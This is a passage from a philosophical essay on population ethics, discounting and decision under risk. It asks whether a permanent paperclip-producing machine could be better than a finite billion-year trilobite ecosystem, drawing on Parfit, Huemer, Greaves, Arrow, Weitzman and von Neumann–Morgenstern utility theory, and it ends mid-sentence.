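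This means that a chain of outcomes, none worse than the one before, can end in one much worse than the first. Parfit imagines people who stop developing at 12, others who stop at 11, and so on down to babies. The best lives at each age may not be superior, in his strong sense, to the best lives at the age just below, but the best adult lives can be superior to the best lives of babies. If the same is true in the spectrum argument, the longer outcome at each step would be at most imprecisely as good as the shorter one, so the first premise would be false.

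He admitted that this was implausible for some individual steps, including the one from the second of the three futures above to the third. He replied that an argument fails if rejecting one of its premises is less implausible than accepting its conclusion. The strength of this defence depends on how bad the conclusion seems. Preferring endless infancy to a full adult life seems terrible to most people. Preferring endless paperclips to a billion years of trilobites might not, and one participant in *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* probably would have chosen the paperclipper.

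Imprecision is also more plausible at some steps than at others. Parfit accepted that comparisons can be fairly precise when only one measurable thing varies, as when one pain is as intense as another but lasts twice as long. A uniform 1% reduction in the same good looks fairly precise too. A defender of the view could answer that no series of such reductions turns a trilobite into a paperclip. At some point the contents must change in kind, and "1% less quality" may then have no clear meaning.

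Even if imprecision blocks the argument, that may not be enough to defend Parfit's view. Fanciullo argues in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion* that the view still leads to two objectionable conclusions. One is nearly identical to the repugnant conclusion, so Fanciullo thinks the view does not avoid the problem.

### A small chance of the higher good

Quality superiority has a separate problem when getting the higher good is uncertain. Huemer discusses it as a problem for lexical priority, the view that a lower good matters only when the higher goods are tied. The term comes from the way dictionaries order words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

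Huemer imagines a donor choosing between poverty relief, which will certainly improve many lives that are barely worth living, and an art school, which has some chance of producing a masterpiece. If the masterpiece were certain, Parfit's perfectionism would seem to imply that the donor should choose the school, however many people the poverty charity could help. But no donation makes a masterpiece certain, so the donor needs to know how large the chance must be to justify choosing the school.

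If any chance of the higher good is enough, almost all charitable money should go to art, because paying nearly anyone to paint has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece. Requiring certainty instead would mean that the higher good never affects a real decision.

A threshold between these extremes gives inconsistent advice, although it looks more sensible. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and two artists each need $10,000 and each have an independent 9% chance of producing a masterpiece. Each gift falls below the threshold when considered separately, so the donor should give the money to the poor instead. But the two gifts together have about a 17% chance of producing at least one masterpiece, so the donor should support both artists.

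Huemer notes that the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith used the same kind of argument in 2006 against absolute moral rules. Their example involves killing a skier who endangers several other people, when nobody is sure whether the skier is doing so intentionally.

Huemer argues against applying the threshold to the whole series of choices. He gives the example of a court system that follows an absolute rule against punishing innocent people. Even if the risk of convicting an innocent person in each trial is a thousandth of the threshold, millions of trials will almost certainly convict at least one. If the threshold applied to the whole series, the rule would therefore forbid nearly any system of criminal justice.

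Infinite numbers don't solve the problem. Philosopher Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* describes a doctor with three drugs that all cure a fatal disease but have a 20%, 1% and one in 100 million chance, respectively, of killing the patient. If a death has infinite negative value, all three drugs have an expected value of minus infinity, and the calculation gives the doctor no reason to prefer the safest.

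Using two separate numbers works better. The doctor compares the drugs by expected deaths and considers lesser harms only in a tie, which correctly selects the safest drug. But the slightest difference in the chance of death would still outweigh any number of headaches. Smith therefore also considers ignoring risks below a certain size, an approach he credits to Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2018), which defends lexical priority against the charge that it always gives unacceptable advice under risk.

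Ignoring small risks again raises the problem that many of them can add up to a large one. Smith proposes deciding which risks to ignore by how abnormal an event would be, instead of how improbable it is. Huemer prefers to give every consideration a finite weight and multiply that weight by the consideration's probability. This avoids the paradoxes but gives up quality superiority, because enough of the lower good can then outweigh the higher one.

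A ceiling has an advantage here because it keeps every value finite, so small chances count for little, as usual. If someone accepts quality superiority without a threshold, even a tiny chance of the ecosystem would seem to be better than the certainty of endless paperclips.

### Whether trilobites have a higher good

The examples that make quality superiority attractive treat human life as the higher-quality option. Parfit's list of what a drab world would lack includes art, science, deep love, friendship and moral goodness, none of which trilobites have. He extends his series of gradually worse lives back through evolution to the earliest sentient animals, which have only slight pleasures, like those of a lizard in the sun. He thinks it would be repugnant to rank any number of these animals above many people living the best human lives. Trilobites would be near the bottom in that comparison,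 where paperclips are in ours.

Kraut's argument has the same limitation. His lower good is an oyster's pleasure, and a trilobite's life seems closer to an oyster's than to Haydn's. His reason for trusting the judgement also doesn't apply here, because nobody has experienced a trilobite's life.

Still, something can be low compared with Haydn and high compared with paperclips. The defender of the finite ecosystem has to say what the ecosystem contains that fits this description. Experience is the obvious candidate, if trilobites had any. But on Kraut's view, only experience makes a life go well, and if the same is true of worlds, paperclips without experiences are worth nothing. The ecosystem is then better because q_p is zero. Quality superiority is needed only if paperclips have some value of their own, of a lower kind.

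Beauty and variety are other candidates for a higher good. But Parfit's best things include aesthetic experience, and no one in the thought experiment is there to have it. A defender could instead say that being alive is a higher good in itself. Huemer mentions people who believe that life has infinite value, but they are arguing about the sanctity of life and the badness of death. Applying their view to the worth of an ancient seabed would take much more argument.

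That step would at least make the difference between the two outcomes look more like Newman's difference between sin and pain, since paperclips aren't even slightly alive. But a critic can still apply the spectrum argument to living things, going from trilobites to simpler animals and then to bacteria. Unless quality superiority fails somewhere along that series, its defender must hold that enough bacteria for a limited time are better than any amount of paperclips forever. Preferring Haydn's life to an oyster's gives little support to that claim.

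## The view that distant value counts for less

Someone can prefer the finite ecosystem without seeing any higher good in trilobites if they reject summation's premise that value counts the same whenever it occurs. If value counts for less the later it comes, an endless supply of paperclips has a finite total value, and most of it may come early.

The discount rate δ measures pure time preference, which is caring less about a year simply because it is distant. The hazard rate h covers doubt about whether the year will arrive. Published discount rates often mix the two, so it is easiest to start with δ alone, assuming each outcome is certain to last its full length.

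### The discounting test

At a constant rate δ, a year that is t years away has a weight of e^(−δt). The arithmetic is the same as for the ceiling on total value, with 1/δ in place of τ. An outcome of quality q that lasts T years is worth

V = ∫₀^T q e^(−δt) dt = (q/δ)(1 − e^(−δT))

A permanent outcome is worth q/δ. The permanent paperclipper is better than the finite ecosystem if q_p/δ is greater than (q_e/δ)(1 − e^(−δT)), which simplifies to

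q_p/q_e > 1 − e^(−δT)

The right-hand side is the share of an endless future's total weight that falls within the ecosystem's lifetime. When T is one billion years, it has the following values.

| Discount rate per year | Ratio q_p/q_e that the permanent paperclipper must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² (1%) | almost exactly 1 |
| 10⁻³ (0.1%) | almost exactly 1 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.99995 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.63 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.095 |
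| 10⁻¹¹ | about 0.01 |
| 10⁻¹² | about 0.001 |

If q_p is 1% of q_e, the two outcomes are equally good at a discount rate of about 1.005 × 10⁻¹¹ a year, or roughly a billionth of 1%. At any higher rate, the finite ecosystem is better.

The rates that economists use in policy work are far higher. A table in *Discounting for climate change*, a survey by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, lists values of δ from 0.1% to 2% a year, except for a 2005 French government report that used zero. According to Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020), the UK government set its rate of pure time preference at 0.5%. At any positive rate in this range, a billion years is worth practically as much as eternity. Even at 0.1%, the share of an endless future's value that comes after the first billion years has more than 434,000 zeros after the decimal point before any other digit.

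These are rates for value itself. The rates that appear in news reports about climate policy are usually for goods, and they come from the Ramsey equation:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The economist William Nordhaus set δ at 1%, η at 2 and g at 2%, which gives a rate of 5%. The growth term doesn't apply to the comparison between trilobites and paperclips, because nobody in either future gets richer and q already measures value.

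Discounting at these rates supports the finite ecosystem, but the billion years its supporters would cite have almost no effect on the result. At 0.1% a year, half of the permanent paperclipper's value arrives in the first 693 years, and an ecosystem a hundred times as good matches all of its value in just over ten years. Anyone who relies on this rate must therefore also prefer eleven years of such an ecosystem to a permanent paperclipper.

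### Arguments for pure time preference

The best-known argument comes from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, whose *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960) showed mathematically that a few simple postulates about how to value an endless future imply impatience, at least for broad classes of futures. The economist Kenneth Arrow, in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995), called this a crushing answer to people who want to treat all generations alike.

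One of the postulates, sensitivity, requires in Arrow's version that a future be better overall if it is better at some time and never worse. Stationarity requires the future to look the same from every point in time. In HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, continuity requires that futures have nearly the same value if they are close enough to each other.

Continuity is hard to reconcile with treating all years equally. If quality rises slightly in every year of an endless future, the new future never differs much from the old one at any moment, so by continuity its value should be only slightly higher. But if every year counts equally, the endless small gains add up to more than any large gain in a single year.

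If q_p is tiny, a permanent paperclipper is at every moment almost the same as a lifeless universe, so by continuity it is only slightly better than one. The finite ecosystem is better than a lifeless universe by a fixed amount, so it must be better than the paperclipper for some small positive q_p. This contradicts the result under summation that any positive q_p is enough to make the paperclipper better.

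However, someone who believes in summing value over time has little reason to accept continuity in this form. For them, a tiny gain that recurs forever adds up to an enormous one, so two futures can be nearly alike at every moment and still differ enormously overall. Greaves reports that the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson questioned the continuity assumption in 1980 and showed that a complete ranking can treat all times alike and still satisfy the remaining axioms.

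A more practical argument for discounting is that it keeps totals finite. Without it, both permanent outcomes have infinite totals, and some endless futures whose quality goes up and down have no total at all. With any positive discount rate δ, the permanent ecosystem is worth q_e/δ and the permanent paperclipper q_p/δ, so the ecosystem is better by a factor of q_e/q_p.

The economist Partha Dasgupta replied that an arbitrarily small rate would be enough to make the totals finite, and Greaves suggests, for example, 10⁻¹⁰⁰ percent a year. At that rate, the permanent paperclipper is better than the finite ecosystem as long as q_p is more than about 10⁻⁹³ times q_e. So the need for finite totals may justify some discounting, but not enough to make the ecosystem the better outcome.

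Arrow's main argument is about saving. Suppose only the first generation can make an investment that gives every later generation a small benefit. Its loss is finite and the gains never stop, so without time preference it should give up nearly everything it has. Arrow thought this was plainly unacceptable. He then considered a more realistic model in which every generation can invest. The best share of income to save in that model is 1/η, and estimates put η at 1.5 or less, so each generation would have to save at least two thirds of its income. Arrow concluded that the rate of pure time preference must be positive, and very tentatively suggested 1%.

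The one-off investment resembles the choice between the finite ecosystem and the permanent paperclipper, since both involve choosing between a small benefit that never ends and a large one that does. But Arrow's case is troubling because one generation sacrifices for everybody else. Nobody sacrifices anything for the paperclipper, so a person can agree that the sacrifice in Arrow's case is too much to ask and still think it would lead to a better future. Some economists keep δ at zero and change other parts of the model. If η were 4, for example, the best savings rate would be 25%.

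Arrow ended with a different justification, that people may give special weight to those close to them. He accepted that each generation morally ought to treat all generations equally, but denied that anyone must fully comply with morality. Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive delta* develops a related case for discounting based on kinship. Most moral philosophers think the rate should be zero, and Mogensen suggests that they may have overlooked reasons that depend on a person's relationship to others. One of Parfit's objections was that such relationships give no reason to discount grave harms.

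This argument gives little reason to discount later trilobites, whatever its merits for human descendants, because a trilobite in year one is no closer kin to the person choosing than a trilobite in year 900 million. Arrow also pointed out that special concern for one's own generation gives all very distant generations the same weight. He cited a survey whose respondents gave only slightly more weight to returns a hundred years away than to returns two hundred years away. If all years after the first century or so count equally, the permanent paperclipper matches the total value of the finite ecosystem after about 100 billion years, just as it does without discounting.

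### Arguments against it

The basic objection is that when an event happens doesn't affect how good it is. Curing a headache is worth the same this year as in any other year, if the person and the circumstances are the same. Greaves traces this appeal to impartiality back to Sidgwick. Frank Ramsey, after whom the equation above is named, wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible" and came from a weak imagination. Even Koopmans said he had an ethical preference for neutrality between generations.

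In a talk to friends at Cambridge, Ramsey said that he applied perspective to time as well as space. The world would eventually cool and everything would die, but the present value of that event, at compound interest, was "almost nothing". Arrow takes this as agreement with discounting. But Ramsey could have been describing only how the world looked to him, since perspective makes distant things look smaller than they are.

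Impatience also conflicts with the principle that a change is an improvement if it benefits somebody and harms nobody. The economist Tyler Cowen made this point in 1992, and Greaves illustrates it with a woman who could live in this century or the next. Suppose her life would go slightly better in the next century, and everyone else would be equally well off either way. It seems better for her to live later, but a positive discount rate can imply that it is worse.

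The same problem arises with ecosystems. Suppose identical trilobites could begin their billion years now or 10,000 years from now, and each would have a slightly better life if they began later. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, the delay reduces the value of the whole ecosystem by a factor of about 22,000. Making every trilobite ten thousand times better off would not compensate.

If the same discount rate applies to the past and the future, past deaths were worse than present ones. At 0.1% a year, the death of one of the last trilobites, some 250 million years ago, would be worse than an identical death today by a factor with more than 100,000 digits. Discounting only the future avoids this absurdity, but then judgements depend on when someone makes them.

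Greaves illustrates this with Ben, who enjoys every doughnut equally but discounts future enjoyment by 60% a day and doesn't discount past enjoyment. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday. By Wednesday he discounts neither option, so he wishes he had waited. He could have predicted this on Monday.

Someone who picks the finite ecosystem because of a 0.1% discount rate is in Ben's position. If they could look back after 200 billion years without discounting the past, they would count 100 billion units for the ecosystem and 200 billion for the paperclipper, and regret their choice. Greaves observes that foreseeable regret is arguably less serious than making a plan while knowing one will try to reverse it, so the objection isn't decisive.

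Cowen and Parfit, among others, replied to the argument from special concern that a person can think distant lives are as valuable as present ones without accepting a duty to maximise total value, however much they must sacrifice. A defender of discounting might answer that the discounted total was only ever a guide to what people should do, not a measure of how good the future is. That answer may justify discounting as policy, but it means discounting can't be used to compare the ecosystem with the paperclipper, since that comparison is about how good each future is.

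Economists are far from agreeing on this dispute. *Government discounting controversies* concludes that arguments for a zero or near-zero δ do not survive close examination. Some economists also argue that a government should discount the future because its citizens do. But their impatience matters because the government acts for them, and the value of an ancient seabed or a pile of paperclips doesn't obviously depend on anyone's impatience. The case for a positive δ is weaker for the four outcomes than for public spending, where people who exist now bear the costs.

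### Discounting because the year may never come

A person with no pure time preference can still end up with the same arithmetic. If an outcome has a constant hazard rate h, the chance that it still exists after t years is e^(−ht). Multiplying each year's quality by that chance and adding up the results gives q/h. Anyone who also discounts for time applies both weights:

Expected value = ∫₀^∞ q e^(−ht) e^(−δt) dt = q/(δ + h)

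The hazard rate and the discount rate add. A system with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year and no discounting scores the same as one that is certain to last forever but has a discount rate of 0.1%. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds the same equivalence for a family line, whose discount rate equals the yearly extinction risk if the line's size is constant. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) accepts discounting future utility by the probability of human extinction, if that probability is persistent and constant. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, which defends utility discounting against objections from Parfit and the philosopher John Broome, also bases the rate on probability.

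This reason for discounting is much easier to accept, because it doesn't make a distant trilobite less valuable than a near one. The size of the discount also depends on the actual risk. Suppose engineers halve a paperclipper's hazard rate from 0.01% to 0.005% a year. With no time preference, its expected value doubles, from 10,000 years' worth of paperclips to 20,000. With δ at 1%, it rises only from about 99.0 years' worth to 99.5.

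The two systems can also have different hazard rates, whereas the same δ applies to both. With no time preference and q_p at 1% of q_e, the paperclipper has the higher expected value if its hazard rate is less than a hundredth of the ecosystem's. With a δ of 0.1%, even a paperclipper that could never fail would be the better choice only if the ecosystem's hazard rate were above 9.9% a year.

A system with a constant hazard rate, however small, has zero chance of lasting forever. For a system to have a real chance of permanence, its hazard rate must fall quickly enough as it ages.

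The Stern Review, Nicholas Stern's report for the UK government on the economics of climate change, is the standard example of a rate based on extinction risk. Stern rejected pure time preference on ethical grounds and used a δ of 0.1% a year to account for the possibility of human extinction. If that risk were constant, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century, but less than a one in 20,000 chance of surviving ten thousand years.

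That may be a reasonable simplification over the next century or two. But the 0.1% is the risk to humans, who are extinct in all four outcomes, so it can't be used to estimate how long trilobites or a self-repairing machine will last.

### Counting the same risk twice

Using such a rate together with explicit chances of survival is also a mistake, because it counts the same risk twice. Suppose a system has a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, and we want to value what it will produce in the year 1,000 years from now. It has about a 37% chance of still existing then, so the expected value of that year's output is 0.37 of its full value. If we then discount by 0.1% a year "to allow for extinction", we multiply by 0.37 again and get about 0.14.

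The commenter's odds show how much damage this can do. Suppose the paperclipper has a 99.99% chance of survival and the ecosystem 0.01%, and that either lasts a billion years if it isn't permanent. A year of the ecosystem is worth 100 units and a year of the paperclipper 1 unit. The person choosing also has a slight time preference of 10⁻¹² a year, which keeps the totals finite.

| Choice | Expected value with survival chances only | Expected value after adding 0.1% for extinction |
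|---|---|---|
| Ecosystem | about 110 billion | about 100,000 |
| Paperclipper | about 1 trillion | about 1,000 |

The paperclipper goes from about nine times better to a hundred times worse. Changing the survival chances has no visible effect on the last column, because at 0.1% a year, a billion years is worth practically as much as forever. The assumptions also contradict each other, because a constant hazard rate of 0.1% leaves practically no chance of lasting a billion years, let alone a 99.99% chance of lasting forever.

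Counting the risk in only one place avoids this. If survival chances already cover it, δ should contain only pure time preference. Oxera makes this easier by listing catastrophic risk separately from the UK government's 0.5%. Stern's rate consists entirely of extinction risk, so a person who shares his ethics and uses explicit survival chances should set δ at zero, which brings them back to summation. *Does a discount rate measure the costs of climate change* argues more generally that a discount rate is at best a poor proxy for the considerations behind it, and the example above shows how a proxy can hide a risk that someone has already counted.

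### Rates that decline

So far δ has been constant, but the economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that uncertainty about the right rate should make the effective rate fall over time. He averages the weights that the possible rates give to a future year, instead of averaging the rates.

Suppose discount rates of 1% and 0.1% are equally likely to be correct. A year 100 years away has a weight of 0.37 at the first rate and 0.90 at the second. The average is about 0.64, which is what a constant rate of 0.45% would give. For a year 1,000 years away, the equivalent rate is 0.17%, and for one 10,000 years away it is 0.11%. At those distances the weight at the higher rate is almost zero, so nearly all of the average comes from the lower rate. Weitzman later applied the method to the opinions of 2,160 economists.

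If 0.1% is the lowest rate anyone takes seriously, the finite ecosystem is still better. But a much lower rate can reverse the ranking even if it is very unlikely to be right. If the qualities are the same as before, and δ has a 99% chance of being 0.1% and a 1% chance of being 10⁻¹², the permanent paperclipper has an expected value of about 10 billion units and the finite ecosystem about 1 billion. A chance of roughly one in nine million that δ is 10⁻¹² would be enough to put the paperclipper ahead.

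The paperclipper's apparent win depends on a choice of units. Weitzman's method measures present value. Christian Gollier, another economist, pointed out in 2004 that measuring future value instead makes the effective rate rise towards the highest possible rate. Greaves explains that neither method follows in general from maximising expected utility. There is a similar choice here about which year's value to hold fixed, and uncertainty about δ doesn't settle it. If a year of trilobites now is worth the same under both possible rates, the tiny rate dominates and the paperclipper wins. The 0.1% rate dominates, and the ecosystem wins, if a year in the far future is held fixed instead.

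Some declining discount rates favor the paperclipper even without any uncertainty. Suppose a year t years away has a weight of 1/(1 + 0.01t). The weight falls by about 1% a year at first and then ever more slowly, and the weights of all future years add up to infinity. A permanent paperclipper of any positive quality q_p must therefore eventually overtake the ecosystem in total value. At 1% of the ecosystem's quality, this would take about 10⁷⁰² years. A machine that lasted a very long time but not forever would gain nothing from this result.

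### Giving the endless future its own weight

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a criterion in 1996 that gives some weight to the endless future directly. It rules out any ranking that depends only on what happens before some date, and also any ranking that depends only on the far future. Arrow considered her axioms plausible. For outcomes like these, a simple version is

V = (1 − w) × δ∫₀^∞ q(t)e^(−δt) dt + w × q_∞

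where q_∞ is the quality that the outcome settles at in the long run, and w is a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying the integral by δ turns the discounted total into an average, so that both parts are on the same scale.

A permanent outcome scores its full quality, q. The finite ecosystem scores (1 − w) × q_e × (1 − e^(−δT)), because its long-run quality is zero. At the discount rates governments use, this is practically (1 − w) × q_e. If w is 0.1, the ecosystem's quality is 100 and the paperclipper's is 1, then the permanent ecosystem scores 100, the finite ecosystem 90, the permanent paperclipper 1 and the finite paperclipper 0.9.

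This improves on ordinary discounting in one respect, because losing the ecosystem after a billion years now counts as a real loss. But the permanent paperclipper is better than the finite ecosystem only if q_p/q_e is greater than 1 − w. If the paperclipper has 1% of the ecosystem's quality, the endless future must get more than 99% of the weight. A person who gives the two parts equal weight would still choose the ecosystem unless a year of paperclips was worth more than half as much as a year of the ecosystem.

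The criterion also has a drawback for anyone who cares about duration rather than permanence. The second part would assign no value to a paperclipper that ran for 10¹⁰⁰ years and then stopped, and at ordinary discount rates the first part would hardly distinguish it from one that stopped after a billion years.

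## How survival chances change the choice

Each choice is a gamble between two of the four outcomes. Someone who picks the paperclipper gets a machine with some chance of lasting forever, and if it fails, they have the finite paperclipper. Likewise, someone who picks the ecosystem gets either the permanent ecosystem or the finite one.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a system which doesn't last forever lasts exactly a billion years, and that all four outcomes have finite utilities. (Under summation the permanent outcomes have infinite totals, which call for other methods.)

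### The condition for choosing the paperclipper

If U stands for the utility of an outcome, the two expected values are

Ecosystem = p_e × U(permanent ecosystem) + (1 − p_e) × U(finite ecosystem)

Paperclipper = p_p × U(permanent paperclipper) + (1 − p_p) × U(finite paperclipper)

Each is easier to read as the utility of the finite outcome plus a chance of something better. The paperclipper, for instance, is worth U(finite paperclipper) + p_p × [U(permanent paperclipper) − U(finite paperclipper)]. If we rewrite the ecosystem's value in the same way and subtract U(finite paperclipper) from both, the paperclipper has the higher expected value when

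p_p × [U(permanent paperclipper) − U(finite paperclipper)] > [U(finite ecosystem) − U(finite paperclipper)] + p_e × [U(permanent ecosystem) − U(finite ecosystem)]

The left-hand side is the value permanence would add to the paperclips, multiplied by the chance that they become permanent. The right-hand side is how much more valuable the ecosystem is than the paperclips if neither lasts, plus the value permanence would add to the ecosystem multiplied by the chance that it becomes permanent.

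Many sets of utilities fit the commenter's ranking. One assigns 0 to the finite paperclipper, 1 to the finite ecosystem, 2 to the permanent paperclipper and 100 to the permanent ecosystem. At the commenter's odds of 99.99% for the machine and 0.01% for the trilobites, the ecosystem's expected value is 0.0001 × 100 + 0.9999 × 1, or 1.0099. The paperclipper's is 0.9999 × 2, or 1.9998, which is nearly twice as high.

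Suppose only the permanent ecosystem's utility changes, from 100 to 10,000. The ranking and the odds stay the same, but the ecosystem now has an expected utility of 1.9999, slightly more than the other choice. The two choices are equal when the permanent ecosystem has a utility of 9,999.

The commenter said only that they might choose the paperclipper, and their ranking supports no stronger claim. Another participant in *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* made a similar point when comparing the paperclipper with an empty future. They preferred the paperclipper, but thought the difference in utility was so small that even a slight probability of some third outcome could easily change their mind.

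With a ceiling on total value, a permanent paperclipper can be better than a finite ecosystem, as the commenter holds, while the ecosystem still has the higher expected value at the commenter's odds. In the earlier example with τ at 100 billion years and q_p at 1% of q_e, the permanent ecosystem is worth 100, the permanent paperclipper 1, the finite ecosystem 0.995 and the finite paperclipper about 0.01. The ecosystem's expected value is about 1.005, and the paperclipper's is just under 1. The ecosystem comes out ahead because its 0.01% chance of being permanent adds about 0.01, which is more than the 0.005 difference between the permanent paperclipper and the finite ecosystem.

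### When the exact numbers don't matter

If the two systems are equally resilient, as in the commenter's other version of the problem, both have the same survival chance p. The ecosystem's lead in expected value is then

p × [U(permanent ecosystem) − U(permanent paperclipper)] + (1 − p) × [U(finite ecosystem) − U(finite paperclipper)]

Both differences are positive, because each compares an ecosystem with a paperclipper that lasts just as long but has lower quality. The ecosystem is therefore better at every value of p, even for someone who cares far more about permanence than quality. A higher p_e can only help the ecosystem, so the paperclipper can be better only if it is more likely to last than the ecosystem.

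Even if the two systems have equal chances of survival, one might fail when the other would have survived. If the same dying sun would end either of them, the ecosystem is better whatever happens. If their fates are independent, the trilobites might die out when the machine would have run forever, and a person with the commenter's ranking would then wish they had chosen the machine. The proof still works because it depends only on the chances of each result.

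Decision theorists call this relation stochastic dominance. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) defines one gamble as dominating another if, for every level of utility, it is at least as likely to reach that level. An ecosystem with the same survival chance as the paperclipper dominates it, however a person ranks the middle two outcomes.

If the finite ecosystem is better than the permanent paperclipper, the ecosystem is the better choice whatever the odds that either survives. The worst outcome of choosing the ecosystem, in which the trilobites die out, is still better than the best outcome of choosing the paperclipper, in which it lasts forever.

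People who discount the future at the rates economists use would choose the finite ecosystem even over a paperclipper that was certain to last forever. So would people who think an ecosystem contains a higher good than any number of paperclips. Nothing we learn about how reliable machines are should change their choice. The odds of survival matter only to someone who ranks the permanent paperclipper above the finite ecosystem and also expects the machine to be more likely to last.

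### How far the odds can move

For that person, some errors in the odds matter much more than others. With utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 100, the condition for the paperclipper becomes 2p_p > 1 + 99p_e, or

p_p > 0.5 + 49.5p_e

| Ecosystem's survival chance | Survival chance the paperclipper must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 50.5% |
| 0.1% | 54.95% |
| 0.5% | 74.75% |
| 1% | 99.5% |
| 2% | impossible |

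With the ecosystem's chance of survival at the commenter's 0.01%, the paperclipper's chance could fall from 99.99% to 51% without changing the choice. The ecosystem's chance has much less room to rise. If the paperclipper's chance stays at 99.99%, the ecosystem becomes the better choice once its own chance passes about 1.01%. Even if the paperclipper were certain to survive, the threshold would be only 1 in 99, which is also about 1.01%.

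Permanence adds 99 units of utility to the ecosystem and only 2 to the paperclips, so one extra percentage point in the trilobites' chance of lasting forever offsets 49.5 points in the machine's. Someone with these utilities would therefore learn more by investigating the trilobites than by checking whether the engineers' 99.99% should be 90%. But it is hard to tell a chance of 0.01% from one of 1% when nobody has seen anything last forever.

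There is also a rough test that doesn't require the machine's survival chance. Measure utility from a lifeless universe, which counts as zero, and assume that none of the outcomes is worse than that. The ecosystem's expected value is at least p_e × U(permanent ecosystem), and the paperclipper's can't be more than U(permanent paperclipper). The ecosystem must therefore win if

p_e > U(permanent paperclipper) / U(permanent ecosystem)

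With a constant discount rate, or with the ceiling used above, the ratio on the right is q_p/q_e. If a year of paperclips is worth 1% of a year of the ecosystem, the ecosystem is the better choice whenever its chance of survival is above 1%. The same test works under summation if "permanent" means the same enormous but finite length of time for both systems.

The test shows how strong the commenter's assumption about the trilobites is. A person who thinks paperclips are nearly worthless needs to be extremely confident that the ecosystem will not last before choosing the paperclipper. The test can't show that the paperclipper is the better choice, since the ecosystem may be better even with a much lower chance of surviving.

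### Where the utilities could come from

The calculations so far have used invented utilities. One way to get real ones is to ask people about simpler gambles, a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put on a mathematical footing in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists the conditions their theorem needs:

- Completeness: any two gambles are comparable, although they may tie.
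- Transitivity: the same condition as in the spectrum argument, applied to gambles.
- Continuity: if an outcome ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same chance of something else doesn't change which of them is better.

If a ranking of gambles meets these conditions, there is a set of utilities whose expected values reproduce it. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. For example, multiplying the first set of utilities by 10 and adding 5 gives the paperclipper an expected value of 24.998 and the ecosystem 15.099, so the paperclipper still ranks higher.

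The method assigns the finite paperclipper a utility of 0 and the permanent ecosystem a utility of 100. It then compares each of the other two outcomes with a gamble between the permanent ecosystem and the finite paperclipper. If a guaranteed permanent paperclipper is exactly as good as a gamble with a 2% chance of the permanent ecosystem, its utility is 2. If a guaranteed finite ecosystem is exactly as good as a gamble with a 1% chance, its utility is 1.

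Somebody who assigns the permanent ecosystem a utility of 10,000 would have answered 0.02% and 0.01%. That person would give up a guaranteed permanent paperclipper for a one in 5,000 chance of the permanent ecosystem, while somebody with the other set of utilities would need at least a one in 50 chance.

In *The Coherence of Good* (1991), a chapter of his book *Weighing Goods*, John Broome argues that betterness itself satisfies the theorem's conditions, so the theorem can apply directly to which gamble is better, not only to which one someone prefers.

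Some of the views already discussed violate continuity or completeness. If any chance of the ecosystem, however small, is better than a guaranteed permanent paperclipper, then no gamble is exactly as good as the paperclipper, and continuity fails. Parfit's imprecise comparisons violate completeness because they aren't ordinary ties.

Utilities obtained this way come from judgements about gambles, so they also can't provide an independent reason for choosing one gamble over another. They can, however, reveal an inconsistency. A person who answered 2% and 1% but refuses the paperclipper at the commenter's odds has to change an answer or reject one of the conditions.

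### Goodness measured before any gamble

The alternative is to measure how good each outcome is, independently of anyone's attitude to risk, and only then consider risk. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) does this for human futures. He counts each year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure as one unit, so a population of 10 billion living that well for a billion years is worth 10¹⁹ units.

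Putting q_p at 1% of q_e works the same way, since it compares one year with another and involves no chances.

But a measure of this kind can settle an uncertain choice only with the further premise that the best gamble is the one with the greatest expected good. Broome (1992) calls this premise Bernoulli's hypothesis in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*. The theorem about utilities doesn't establish it, because the utilities that represent a ranking of gambles need not be proportional to goodness.

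The gap can change the result. Suppose the four outcomes contain 0, 1, 2 and 10,000 units of goodness, and the utilities inferred from a person's answers about gambles are the square roots of those amounts: 0, 1, 1.41 and 100. Both scales rank the outcomes in the same order. At the commenter's odds, the ecosystem has slightly more expected goodness (1.9999 against 1.9998), but the paperclipper has higher expected utility (1.41 against 1.01).

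Economists have argued over a version of this problem for decades. John Harsanyi treated von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities as measures of individual well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that he had given no reason to think the utility scale matches the well-being scale. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that words like "well-being" had no single precise quantitative meaning before decision theory. On this account, Harsanyi was making a vague quantity precise, so there was no exact earlier scale for his to match.

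Greaves's argument seems quite plausible for trilobites and paperclips. Most people can say which they think is better, but few could say whether it is 50 or 5,000 times better without a procedure to work it out. At least two procedures exist, one that trades years against years and one that trades chances against certainties, and they may give different answers. A person who uses both should check whether the answers match before relying on either.

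### Aversion to risk

Even someone who accepts a prior measure of goodness may reject Bernoulli's hypothesis. Pettigrew's example is Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none, which gives an expected total of 50. It seems rational for her to choose the first reserve.

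The philosopher Lara Buchak built a theory around choices like this in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. Her *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017) describes attitudes to risk as a third component of rational choice, separate from utilities and probabilities. For a gamble with two possible results, her rule is

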